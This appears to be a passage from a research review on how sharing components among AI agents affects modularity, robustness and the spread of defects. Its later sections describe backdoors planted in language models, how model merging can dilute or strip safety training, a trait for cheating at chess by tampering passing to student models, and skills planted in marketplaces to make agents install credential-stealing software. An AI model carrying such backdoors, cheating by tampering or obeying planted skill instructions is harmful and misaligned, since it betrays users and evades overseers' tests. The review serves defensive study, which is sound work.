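Components can also become modular without any exchange. Salatiello reviews several other explanations, of which changing goals is the best known. If some parts of a task change while others stay the same, a modular system can adjust one part and leave the rest alone. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon reported that changing goals produced modular networks in simulated evolution. The task was to detect patterns in the left and right halves of a tiny image, and the goal alternated between detecting a pattern on both sides and detecting one on either side. The networks evolved a separate module for each side and a small final part that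 combined the two results.

In 2022, a group of researchers tried and failed to replicate the neural-network version of this experiment. Across a wide range of settings, their networks were no more modular with alternating goals than with a fixed one. They used a simpler rule for choosing parents than the original experiment did, and they didn't repeat Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, with logic circuits. But if varying goals are a general cause of modularity, these differences shouldn't matter much.

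The group suggested that alternating between the same two goals may favour a non-modular network that handles that particular switch well. A modular network might have an advantage only if the goals kept changing in ways it hadn't met before. Partners that are too similar create a similar problem, because in both cases a component can succeed by fitting a few familiar conditions.

A penalty on connections is another possible cause of modularity. Salatiello cites work by Clune and colleagues in which networks that evolved under such a penalty became modular in a constant environment. The penalty tends to preserve connections within a subtask and remove those between subtasks. In related work, networks with a bias towards short connections divided tasks into subtasks and were less prone to forget old tasks when they learned new ones.

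There is also evidence that training on several tasks makes neural networks more modular, including image-recognition networks and recurrent networks, which process information in sequence. Salatiello suggests this may be the same effect that varying goals produces.

These rival explanations make it hard to attribute modularity in AI systems to sharing. Agents that share components usually work on many different tasks, and their designers often keep components small to save memory and communication. If such agents were more modular than an agent that works alone on one task, the variety of tasks or the limit on size could explain the difference. A test of sharing would have to give agents that don't share components the same tasks and the same limits.

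### Neural networks with changing partners

Dropout, a standard method of training neural networks, applies the mixability idea to single neurons. At each training step, it switches off a random selection of neurons, so no neuron can depend on particular others being active. Hinton and his colleagues, who developed dropout, cited mixability theory as one motivation. However, a network can also keep working when neurons are missing by storing the same information in several places. This makes each neuron less dependent on its partners but doesn't divide the work between them.

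Module swapping applies the same idea to larger parts. In 2016, Devin and colleagues split robot policies into a robot module and a task module, then trained each module in several combinations. Three robot modules and three task modules can form nine policies. If training covers eight of them, engineers can assemble the ninth from two modules that were each trained with other modules. In simulation, modules trained this way could work in combinations that training had left out.

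In *One Policy to Control Them All*, Huang, Mordatch and Pathak (2020) went further and used copies of a single module to control every limb of many simulated bodies. Each copy senses only its own limb, decides how hard to turn the joint, and exchanges messages of 32 numbers with the copies on neighbouring limbs. The researchers trained the module on walkers, hoppers, humanoids and cheetahs with different sets of limbs. Because all copies share the same weights, the module had to control feet as well as thighs, in bodies with few or many limbs.

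Without further training, the module also earned high rewards on the 20% of variants of each kind of body that the researchers had held back. An ordinary network that controlled all the limbs at once did poorly when it had to learn many bodies together. The repeated module therefore had an advantage with many bodies, but not on a single walker, where it earned a reward of 3,215 and the ordinary network earned 3,593, a difference within the margin of error.

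But the copies relied heavily on messages from each other. They did best when messages travelled from the outer limbs to the torso and back. With messages in only one direction, they failed to control walkers with two or three limbs. The message from the torso came to follow the rhythm of the whole body's movement, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a central controller emerging from identical parts. Training with many partners therefore produced a module that was highly swappable but still depended on its neighbours.

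In an earlier system, the combinations changed while the agents were acting. Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Control Self-Assembling Morphologies*, dropped six separate limbs into a simulated arena, where they could attach and detach to stand up or move around. All the limbs shared one policy. After training with six limbs, the policy could still build a tower with three or twelve. An ordinary network that controlled all the limbs together performed well with up to three limbs but not with four to six.

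These experiments show that training with varied partners can make a component work with new ones. They don't show that sharing creates modules, because the researchers chose the boundaries between modules in each case. The experiments with limbs also used only one set of weights, so there was no selection among different versions of a module for how well they combined with others.

### Testing the idea on agents that share

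MOSAIC has the same limitation. Each task has its own mask from the start, so the masks are swappable by design. Nath and colleagues' experiments compared how well agents performed and did not measure how modular their masks became. If anything, borrowing makes a mask harder to take apart, because agents merge borrowed masks into their own.

FlexOlmo's separately trained experts can work together because they all trained with the same public expert, so their compatibility isn't a result of repeated exchange either. If the mixability argument is right, these experts should depend on the public expert and might fit poorly into a model without it.

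Skill files may be a better place to look for selection, since agents can write several versions and discard the weaker ones. SkillGen keeps the version that most helps the model that wrote it, which is like judging the specialist only with partner 1. Its skills seemed to do harm more often when other models used them. Engineers could instead test each version with several models and keep the one with the best average result, which would select directly for mixability.

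*Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* suggests a way to measure whether sharing makes learned components more modular. In its simulations, learners build up a repertoire by choosing an option for each step of a task, and they can combine options copied from several others. To measure how well the population's options mix, the researchers randomly assembled 1,000 new repertoires from the options that had survived 60 generations. A population can contain several excellent repertoires and still do badly on this test if their parts work only in the original combinations.

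The same test would work for AI agents. Researchers could train two groups on the same tasks with the same size limits, letting only one group exchange components, then assemble components from each group at random and compare how well the combinations perform. That would measure only how swappable the components are. To find out whether they had also become more specialised, researchers would need something like Misevic's other test, disabling one part at a time and recording which abilities are lost.

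## Does sharing make a population of agents more robust?

Sharing can make a population more or less robust, depending on the disturbance. Agents that exchange masks keep most of the benefit of sharing even when nearly all their requests to one another fail, and simulated gene networks that exchange parts become better at tolerating damage. But robots that all run one policy can cope much worse with noise than robots with separate policies. Experiments on unfamiliar surroundings are only indirect evidence, because they have mostly varied how different the parts of a group are, not whether they share anything.

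### Lost connections

Agents that share depend on connections, which isolated learners don't need. Nath and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of sharing remains when connections fail, using 12 L2D2-C agents learning 16 maze tasks. They randomly cancelled the agents' requests for better masks, with a probability between 0 and 100%. At 100%, the agents learned in isolation, so the test varied how much they shared.

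The table shows the average number of messages per agent over five runs.

| Requests cancelled | Requests sent | Replies | Masks transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,706 | 187 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 1,356 | 95 | 27.5 |
| 75% | 674 | 51 | 25.0 |
| 95% | 136 | 19 | 15.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group's performance hardly changed until communication stopped completely. With 95% of requests cancelled, agents still received more than half as many masks as they did with perfect connections.

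Agents can tolerate failed requests because most requests are redundant. With perfect connections, only about one request in 95 led to a transfer. An agent whose request fails keeps training and asks again later. If each request fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of n requests gets through is 1 − pⁿ. When p is 0.95, that chance is 64% for 20 requests and 90% for 45. Nath and colleagues add that agents keep learning while they are cut off, so they have more to share when the connection returns.

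The calculation assumes that each request fails independently. A robot that is out of radio range for a whole task would lose all its requests, and asking again wouldn't help. The experiment didn't include such long outages.

Noise can also corrupt messages without blocking them. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (2026) reports that a mixed robot team performed only 4.57% worse with a signal about twice as strong as the noise than with a perfect channel. However, the robots used these messages to coordinate their actions, not to share learned components, so this is evidence about communication more than about sharing.

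### Lost agents

L2D2-C agents can join or leave the group at any time. Each keeps a list of known peers and contacts those that are online. But the experiment removed connections, not agents, so it doesn't show how much knowledge a group loses when a member fails.

Sharing copies of a mask should make the group less likely to lose it when agents fail. If k agents hold a mask and each fails independently with probability q, the group loses the mask with probability qᵏ. When q is 10%, a mask held by one agent has a 10% chance of being lost, compared with 0.1% for a mask held by three.

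Sharing doesn't always create these copies. L2D2-C agents request masks only for tasks they face, so a mask for a rare task may have just one holder. MOSAIC agents merge borrowed masks into their own. If an agent fails, some of what it learned may survive in its peers' masks, but no other agent has a working copy of its mask. Engineers could store a copy of every component on a server, but this would protect isolated learners equally well.

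### Damage to a component

The best evidence that exchange protects components against damage comes from simulated evolution. In 2006, Azevedo and colleagues compared simulated gene networks that evolved with and without exchange. *Recombination and mutational robustness in neutral fitness landscapes* describes their model, in which a table of numbers records how strongly each gene affects the others, and a network survives if its genes settle into a stable pattern of activity.

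Exchange can break up combinations of genes that depend on one another, so two working parents can produce a network that fails. Networks that tolerate this reshuffling leave more surviving offspring. This tolerance also protects them against mutations, which are random changes to the numbers in the table. Misevic's programs, which swapped code, gained a similar tolerance.

*An Evolving Genetic Architecture Interacts with Hill–Robertson Interference* (Whitlock, Peck and colleagues, 2016) studied the effect in larger networks and in populations of 10 to 10,000. Each network had 100 genes, and about five genes influenced each one. With exchange, an offspring took each gene's complete set of controls from one parent or the other. Every offspring received one mutation on average, and its fitness depended on how closely its gene activity matched a fixed target.

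The researchers measured fragility as the rate of harmful mutations:

U_d = U(p_d + p_l)

U is the average number of mutations per offspring, p_d is the proportion that reduce fitness without killing, and p_l is the proportion that kill. These proportions were estimated by making 100 copies of a network, changing one number in each, and counting how many became less fit. In a large population, average fitness settles near e^(−U_d). If U_d fell from 0.25 to 0.20, average fitness would rise from about 0.78 to 0.82.

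After 10,000 generations, populations with exchange had a lower rate of harmful mutations, mainly because fewer mutations were lethal and more had no effect. In the largest populations, average fitness was about 4% higher with exchange than without. During the first ten generations, however, fitness fell faster in large populations with exchange, because reshuffling broke up combinations that had worked.

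Whitlock and colleagues attribute the lower rate partly to the pressure to survive reshuffling. Exchange also makes selection more efficient. Without it, a gene variant that makes a network more robust can die out because its network happens to carry a harmful mutation. The pressure to survive reshuffling mattered more than this efficiency at every population size they examined, but efficiency was more important in larger populations than in smaller ones.

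*Balancing Robustness and Evolvability*, a commentary on early results of this kind, describes another possible cause of robustness to mutation. Organisms that have evolved to cope with changing surroundings may also be able to compensate for mutations. This can't explain the results of Whitlock and colleagues, because their simulated environment never changed.

However, the benefit of exchange disappeared when Whitlock and colleagues reduced the mutation rate to a tenth, and also when only about two genes influenced each gene. In populations of 1,000 that could evolve their own rate of exchange, the rate rose only to about one switch between parents for every five offspring. *Effects of Ploidy and Recombination on Evolution of Robustness* modelled a gene network from real embryos and found that exchange had little effect when organisms carried one copy of each gene. The runs may have been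 too short, or the populations too small, for the effect to appear.

These experiments varied exchange, but the robustness came from selection, which removed fragile networks over thousands of generations. An agent that copies a peer's mask once does not go through this selection. AI components might become more tolerant of damage if agents repeatedly recombined them and kept only those that still worked. Researchers could test this by changing a few weights at random and measuring how much each component's performance drops.

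### Noise and shared policies

In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) trained pairs of robots that either shared one set of weights or had separate weights. Both kinds of pair used the same network design, and the robots sent each other their observations.

One task involved a heavy robot and a light robot on a line. The pair's reward rose with the speed of the faster robot and fell with the energy both robots used. The best plan is for the light robot to drive while the heavy one stays still, and robots with separate policies learned to do this. A shared policy can't distinguish the robots while both are stationary, so at first both push. The light robot speeds up more, and the policy then keeps the faster robot moving and stops the slower one.

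This works until noise makes the slower robot look faster, which causes the heavy robot to start driving. Suppose each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.3 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If the true speeds differ by 0.1, the readings come out in the wrong order about 35% of the time. If they differ by 0.3, this falls to 12.5%. Noise of this size had no effect on the separate policies, because neither robot needed to know the speeds.

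In another task, two identical robots approached each other in a narrow corridor, and one had to pull into a recess to let the other pass. The separate policies learned this in 20 rounds of training, while the shared policy needed about 300. Both then completed all ten simulated runs within 15 seconds. On real robots, the separate policies did as well as in simulation, but the shared policy finished only five of ten runs within a minute. It relied on noisy speed estimates to decide which robot should give way, so the robots kept swapping roles near the recess.

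A shared policy can handle noise worse than separate policies even when the agents train with that noise. Bettini and colleagues trained two robots to carry an unevenly weighted bar through a gap, with different amounts of noise in their observations. Without noise, robots that shared a policy and robots with separate policies both solved the task. At a noise level of 0.2, the separate policies succeeded more than 80% of the time and the shared policy less than 40%.

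All these tasks require robots to behave differently from each other, which already puts full sharing at a disadvantage. When robots should all behave alike, Bettini and colleagues expect separate policies to learn the same behaviour as a shared one, only less efficiently, so sharing may not reduce robustness in those tasks. The shared policy also had no memory and no labels for the robots, either of which might have helped a robot keep its role when the readings were noisy. The results are strong evidence against letting a shared policy work out roles from noisy observations, but weaker evidence against sharing weights in general.

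### Machines made of different parts

*Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines* (Hein and Bongard, 2026) tested how well machines made of smaller machines cope with new surroundings. The study began with 100 simulated bodies made of springs and weights. Each had a different shape and had learned to move right on flat ground.

Hein and Bongard then trained connectors, each made of five springs with its own neural network, to join two bodies and keep the pair moving to the right. They trained some connectors only on pairs of clones and others only on pairs of different bodies. Each connector held its pair together either weakly or strongly. They then tested the pairs in 12 new environments, including ice, sand, wind and steps, with no further learning allowed.

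Single bodies travelled almost four body lengths on flat ground but only a little over two in the new environments. The best performers there were pairs of different bodies joined by weak connectors that had also trained on different bodies. Pairs with strong connectors did poorly.

Connectors changed the movement of the worse body more than that of the better one, and connectors trained on different bodies changed the worse one most. This suggests that mixed pairs don't do better only because at least one of their bodies is likely to cope with any given environment. If that were the only reason, connectors should have learned to interfere as little as possible.

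Hein and Bongard suggest that training on different bodies exposes a connector to a wider range of disruptions. As evidence, they compared the sensor readings that connectors received during training with those from the new environments. The new readings mostly resembled the training readings for connectors trained on different bodies, but many did not for connectors trained on clones. The advantage of training on different bodies also grew when they chained copies of the bodies and connectors, without retraining, into machines with 5, 10 or 20 parts.

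This experiment varied diversity but kept the amount of reuse constant, since every connector trained on 100 pairs in each condition. Still, the result extends the mixability argument from new partners to new environments. A shared component that has worked with dissimilar partners may also be better prepared for a new environment.

Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020), in *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, also varied diversity, using three evolutionary algorithms to design simulated robots from up to 20 modules. One algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps good robots of many body types even when a different type performs better overall. It produced the most varied bodies, and its populations regained their performance better after a move to harder terrain. But MAP-Elites also produced the best robots before the move, so variety may not explain the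 whole advantage.

Sharing could weaken this kind of protection by making agents more alike. In SAPIENS, the fully connected group had the least varied experience overall. Agents that exchange a few modules but otherwise keep their own policies should lose less variety, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Identical and different backups

A group can keep working after one part fails if another part can do the same job. The backup may be an identical copy, or it may do the job in a different way. Biologists call the second arrangement degeneracy, and it protects against failures that identical copies would share.

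Suppose three robot arms can each open a door. Each arm has a 10% chance of a mechanical breakdown, independently of the others. There is also a 2% chance that the door has a kind of handle that a given policy can't recognise. If all the arms run the same policy, they all fail on the same handles. The chance that no arm opens the door is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 2.1%

Adding seven more identical arms reduces this only to about 2.0%.

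Suppose instead that each arm has a different policy, and the policies fail on unrelated handles. Each arm still fails 11.8% of the time, from one cause or the other, but the chance that all three fail is 0.118³, or about 0.16%. Even if the different policies were worse and each arm failed 27% of the time, all three would fail together slightly less often than three arms sharing one policy.

Separately trained systems often make the same mistakes, so the real advantage is usually smaller than this calculation suggests. Different backups also take more work, because engineers have to develop several policies, and Hein and Bongard note that coordinating dissimilar parts can take substantial design effort.

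Identical backups can also hide damage. *Effects of Ploidy and Recombination on Evolution of Robustness* discusses organisms that start with two identical copies of every gene. Theory predicts that harmful mutations will build up quickly in one copy while the other still works, and will persist without genetic exchange to remove them. Spare robots carry a similar risk if engineers only check that the whole group can do the job, so engineers need to test each backup with the others switched off.

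### What average reward can hide

Average reward is a poor measure of robustness because it gives little weight to rare situations. If a situation comes up in 1% of attempts, an agent that always fails in it can still earn about 99% of the possible reward.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a remedy from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for unusual cases. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve onion soup together. Each test put an agent in a situation where the right action was obvious to a person, and checked whether the agent took it within a time limit. There were three kinds of test:

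- Some involved unusual states of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter.
- Others involved a difficult partner, such as one who needs to get past the agent to deliver a soup.
- The rest required memory, such as noticing that the partner has stopped playing and taking over the partner's work.

The researchers created several versions of each situation because small details such as an object's position could change what an agent did. None of the agents they trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

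They also measured average reward with 20 simulated partners that the agents hadn't trained with, and the results often didn't match the test scores. When agents began their training games from situations taken from human play, their test scores rose, but average reward stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of two kinds of simulated human partner, rather than one, raised average reward but left the test scores about the same. Someone who looked only at reward would have missed the improvement in the first case and overestimated it in the second.

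Knott and colleagues didn't vary sharing, but their method would suit a direct test of whether sharing makes agents more robust. Researchers could train isolated agents, agents that exchange modules and agents that all run the same policy under the same conditions. They could then apply one disturbance at a time, such as lost connections, lost agents, damaged weights, noisy observations or new surroundings. Small tests of unusual cases would show failures that are hidden in the average.

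The test would need to record each group's performance with and without the disturbance. Suppose noise lowers a sharing group's score from 26 to 20 and an isolated group's from 10 to 9. The sharing group has lost 23% of its score and the isolated group only 10%, but the sharing group still performs better. A company choosing between them might care most about the final score, while someone studying robustness would also want to know why the sharing group lost more.

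Researchers should also record which agents fail on the same test. Two groups of ten agents could each fail 10% of the time and so have the same average score. But if the failures are scattered in one group and all ten agents fail together in the other, only the first group would usually have an agent able to take over when another fails.

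## How does a defect in a shared component spread, and what limits it?

A defect in a shared component spreads if each copy leads, on average, to more than one further copy. Agents can prevent this by testing components before adopting them, but ordinary tests miss defects that stay hidden in normal use, and agents that all run the same test miss the same defects. Averaging several models weakens behaviour planted in one of them, by about 75% in one set of experiments, though newer kinds of planted behaviour can survive averaging. The best-documented cases outside the laboratory involve written skills. In February 2026, a security company reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 in one public marketplace. That summer, one family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million installs.

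### Errors, unwanted traits and planted defects

An unintended error, such as a missing lock check in a door-opening skill, usually lowers performance on ordinary tasks. A test like SkillGen's, which compares an agent's results with and without a skill, therefore has a good chance of catching it.

An unwanted trait is a tendency that a component acquires along with its useful ability. For example, an adapter trained to write sales emails might also make a model flatter its users. The emails may be excellent, so testing them won't reveal the flattery unless someone looks for it.

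A defect planted in weights on purpose is often a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) points out that a backdoored model behaves as expected on ordinary inputs, which makes the backdoor hard to detect. A good average score is therefore almost no evidence that a component has no backdoor.

Choosing components by performance can help a hidden defect spread. MOSAIC agents request masks from peers with higher scores, so if the best mask in a group had a backdoor, it would get requests from more agents than a mediocre mask without one.

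### A simple model of spread

Suppose that each agent holding a component passes it to n others, and that each of them independently rejects a defective copy with probability c. Each defective copy then leads to an average of

R = n(1 − c)

further copies. If agents pass components to three others and reject 60% of defective ones, R is 1.2 and the defect grows. If they reject 70%, R is 0.9 and it dies out. Starting from one defective component, ten rounds of sharing produce about 31 further copies at R = 1.2. At R = 0.9, the average total never exceeds nine, however long the sharing continues.

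To keep R below one when each agent shares a component with n others, the recipients must reject more than 1 − 1/n of defective copies. This threshold is two thirds for three recipients, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. A public marketplace, where one upload can reach thousands of agents, therefore needs a much better check than a small group of neighbours does.

Luck also matters while there are few copies. At R = 1.2, a single defective component still has a 56% chance of dying out, because its first few recipients may all reject it. But someone who plants a defect can release it several times, and the chance that five separate releases all die out is about 5%.

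The model assumes that there are always new recipients. In a real group, growth slows once most agents have already received the component.

### When everyone uses the same check

The model also assumes that agents check components independently. If they all run the same scanner with the same settings, a defect that gets past one agent's check will get past the others too.

Suppose each agent passes components to three others, and each recipient's check catches 70% of defects. If the checks are independent, each affected agent passes any given defect on to an average of 0.9 others (R = 0.9). If all agents use the same check, 70% of defects are caught at the first recipient, but the other 30% pass every check. For those defects, R is 3, and the tenth round alone produces 59,049 copies if there are enough recipients.

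Adding a second check helps only if it catches defects the first one misses. Two independent checks that each catch 70% of defects together let through 9%, but two scanners that look for the same patterns could let through nearly 30%, hardly better than one. Agents built on the same language model may also miss the same defects if they use that model to judge the components they receive.

### Planted behaviour in merged weights

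An agent that loads a single adapter receives any defect in it at full strength. Merging models by averaging them dilutes a defect, so if only one of n models contains a harmful change τ, the merged model contains τ/n.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested whether this dilution could be used as a defence. They planted a different backdoor in each of five small language models that classified text. Each backdoor made its model give a chosen wrong label whenever the text contained a trigger. They then averaged the weights of these five models together with those of one clean model.

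The table shows how often text with a trigger received the chosen label, in per cent, averaged over the five backdoors.

| Task | Single model with a backdoor | Six models averaged | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 |
| Detecting offensive language | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 |
| Sorting news by topic | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Judging whether a passage answers a question | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 |

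A clean model also sometimes gives the chosen label by mistake. The averaged models gave it between 0.7 and 11.1 percentage points more often than a clean model, so most of the planted effect was gone. Their accuracy on ordinary text was about the same as before.

Averaging weakened the backdoors even without a clean model. On the reviews, when one backdoored model was averaged with one clean model, the backdoor still succeeded between 35% and 66% of the time, depending on the backdoor. When all five backdoored models were averaged without the clean one, the success rate was between 4% and 49%. It fell because the backdoors differed, so the other four models diluted each one. If all five models had copied the same defect from a common source, averaging would have preserved it.

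However, *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a newer kind of planted behaviour still succeeded more than 87.5% of the time after the same averaging of two or three models, though it weakened as the number of models grew.

A trigger can also affect tasks it wasn't meant for. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) measured how often triggers changed the answers on other tasks. For one kind of planted behaviour, the rate rose from 55.58% in individual models to 69.64% in merged ones, and for another it rose from 39.97% to 59.01%. Engineers who test a merged model only on the suspect component's task could therefore miss the trigger's effects on other tasks.

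### How merging can weaken or restore safety training

Merging can also produce unwanted traits that nobody planted. Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests and avoid abusive language, and merging can dilute the effects of that training, just as it can dilute any other change in the weights.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruction-tuned models with its base model in varying proportions. As the base model's share increased, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's level, roughly 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that merging creates no new risk for the community, because the base model is already public. That argument is reasonable for judging what a malicious person could do, but it doesn't help a user who expects the merged model to be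 as safe as the tuned one.

Merging can make a model more or less safe, depending on what engineers merge. Fine-tuning a safe model for a new task can erode its safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that merging the fine-tuned model with the original reduced this loss and improved performance on the new task. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) added a task vector for safety to models specialized in medicine and finance, which made them substantially safer with little or no loss of expertise. However, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that subtracting such a vector can remove a model's safety training.

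### Protecting merged models

Engineers need to test the merged model as well as its parts. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports merged models that gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time, although each original model had appeared safe alone.

They can also combine weights with a method that resists outliers, such as taking the median change. Suppose that five models change the same weight by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. The average change is 0.7, mostly because of the last model, while the median is 0.1. A single extreme change has little effect on the median, whether it comes from a training fault or from tampering.

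However, an unusual change may be what makes a specialist useful. If only one of five models can open doors, a merging method that discards whatever only one model has learned may remove that ability. Arora and colleagues largely avoided this problem because all six models in each merge did the same task. RAM, the merging method designed for agents, keeps changes that only one model has learned, which should preserve rare skills but presumably rare defects too.

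More targeted defences try to separate a backdoor from the useful changes. *From Parameters to Feature Space* found that one existing method, IBVS, did this poorly. With IBVS, the backdoor still succeeded 64.18% of the time on its intended task, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about 21%. The paper's own method weakened the backdoors while preserving accuracy in both fully fine-tuned models and adapters.

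### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Agents can pass on a trait without sharing any weights. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student its favourite animal, it sometimes says it loves cats.

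The effect is much stronger if both models started from the same weights. According to Cloud and colleagues, as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), this is because imitating a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights in the direction of the teacher's own changes.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the common starting weights, and let g measure how much each weight affects the output for a particular list of numbers. If the changes are small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η(g · δ)g, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

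η(g · δ)²

which can't be negative. The student's first steps therefore never lead away from the teacher's weights, whatever the training data is about. If the student started from different weights, g would be different too, and the steps need have no connection to the teacher's love of cats.

### How much depends on a common starting model

Tang and colleagues tested this with small language models that differed in controlled ways. They compared student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured an animal with control students trained on numbers from an ordinary model. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded every control's. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal among those students.

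| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

In this experiment, the effect occurred only rarely without a common starting point, and it was usually tiny when it did. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a common starting point is necessary.

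Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students trained on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen model that had been prompted to love cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models for three animals. Detecting weak effects may take more data or more runs.

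Ordinary text may carry traits further than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through text that researchers had filtered to remove references to those preferences.

Agents in systems such as MOSAIC need a common backbone to exchange masks. If they also trained on one another's output, hidden traits would spread most easily because of that shared backbone. Distillation between agents with different backbones is probably less likely to pass on an unrelated trait.

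### From favourite animals to cheating

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that traits more complex than a harmless preference for an animal can pass between models with the same base.

Training one teacher model to count letters in text raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. A student trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions reached 59.8%. Another teacher had learned to answer in French if a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did the same for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. The student had therefore learned part of a rule that did not appear in its training data.

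The researchers also tested whether a tendency to cheat would spread, using a chess game that a model could win only by tampering with it. After training on numbers from a teacher that cheated, students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from teachers without this tendency.

In every experiment the student acquired less of the trait than its teacher had. For several of the tests, Dubiński and colleagues chose settings that produced strong transfer, so the results show that such transfer is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

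Nief and colleagues describe subliminal learning as fragile. In their experiments it was strongest with adapters of intermediate width, and it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. Tang and colleagues dispute the second finding because they observed transfer in a small model even when they trained all its weights.

### Keeping hidden traits out of training data

Traits spread in these experiments even though researchers had removed every mention of them from the data. Other changes to the data have had mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher used it, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of small models and 5–36% in another. Shuffling also preserves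 these frequencies, so it may not protect every student.

Starting the student from a different model is more promising, at least when the data consists of numbers. Engineers can also train a second student on the original model's answers to the same prompts. If the first student behaves differently from the second, the teacher's changes are a likely cause. However, this comparison only reveals behaviour that engineers test for, and even a broad set of tests may miss an unusual trait.

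Whether a test reveals what a student has learned can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student to favour wolves with a particular system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. With the same prompt, it named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without the prompt, the figure was only 12.9%, so an engineer who tested the student only that way could have concluded that it had learned almost nothing.

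Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with about the same preference could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on how their own training documents expressed the preference. They therefore recommend examining a teacher's training data as well as its behaviour.

### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Skill files are easy to copy and can include code, so an attacker can target many agents without tampering with any weights. ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the AI assistant OpenClaw, let anyone upload skills if their GitHub account was at least one week old, according to The Hacker News.

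Koi (2026), a security company, checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign, which tricked users and agents into installing software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. By 16 February, Koi had raised its count to 824 among more than 10,700 skills. These figures come from Koi, which sells protection against this kind of attack.

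The share of malicious skills fell from about 12% to about 8% as the marketplace grew. Academic studies of larger collections found much lower shares. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a snapshot of 98,380, or about 0.16%. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and found 82 that hid a malicious purpose behind apparently useful functions.

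The studies covered different marketplaces and used different standards of proof, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The figures also depend heavily on a few attackers. In the snapshot of 98,380 skills, one actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious activity. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories and concluded that they reflected a few large campaigns.

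These campaigns fit the calculation about repeated releases, because an attacker who uploads hundreds of skills needs only a few to pass. But most users download skills directly from the marketplace rather than through a chain of agents passing on copies. The marketplace's check therefore works like the common check described earlier, and a failure there exposes everyone who relies on it.

### The skills that became malicious later

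In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a campaign on skills.sh, another public marketplace. On 2 July, an attacker copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an account with a very similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July and were still harmless. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions that led agents to run software that steals passwords and other credentials.

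By 2 August, the family of skills had more than 1.7 million combined installs, a total that can count one user many times. Zenity Labs, also a security vendor, doesn't know how many people were affected. The companies that hosted the skills removed them within 12 hours of Zenity reporting them.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Other researchers spotted one within two hours and the other within one, whereas the malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks. A much faster response to harmful skills therefore seems possible.

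### Scanning skills before adoption

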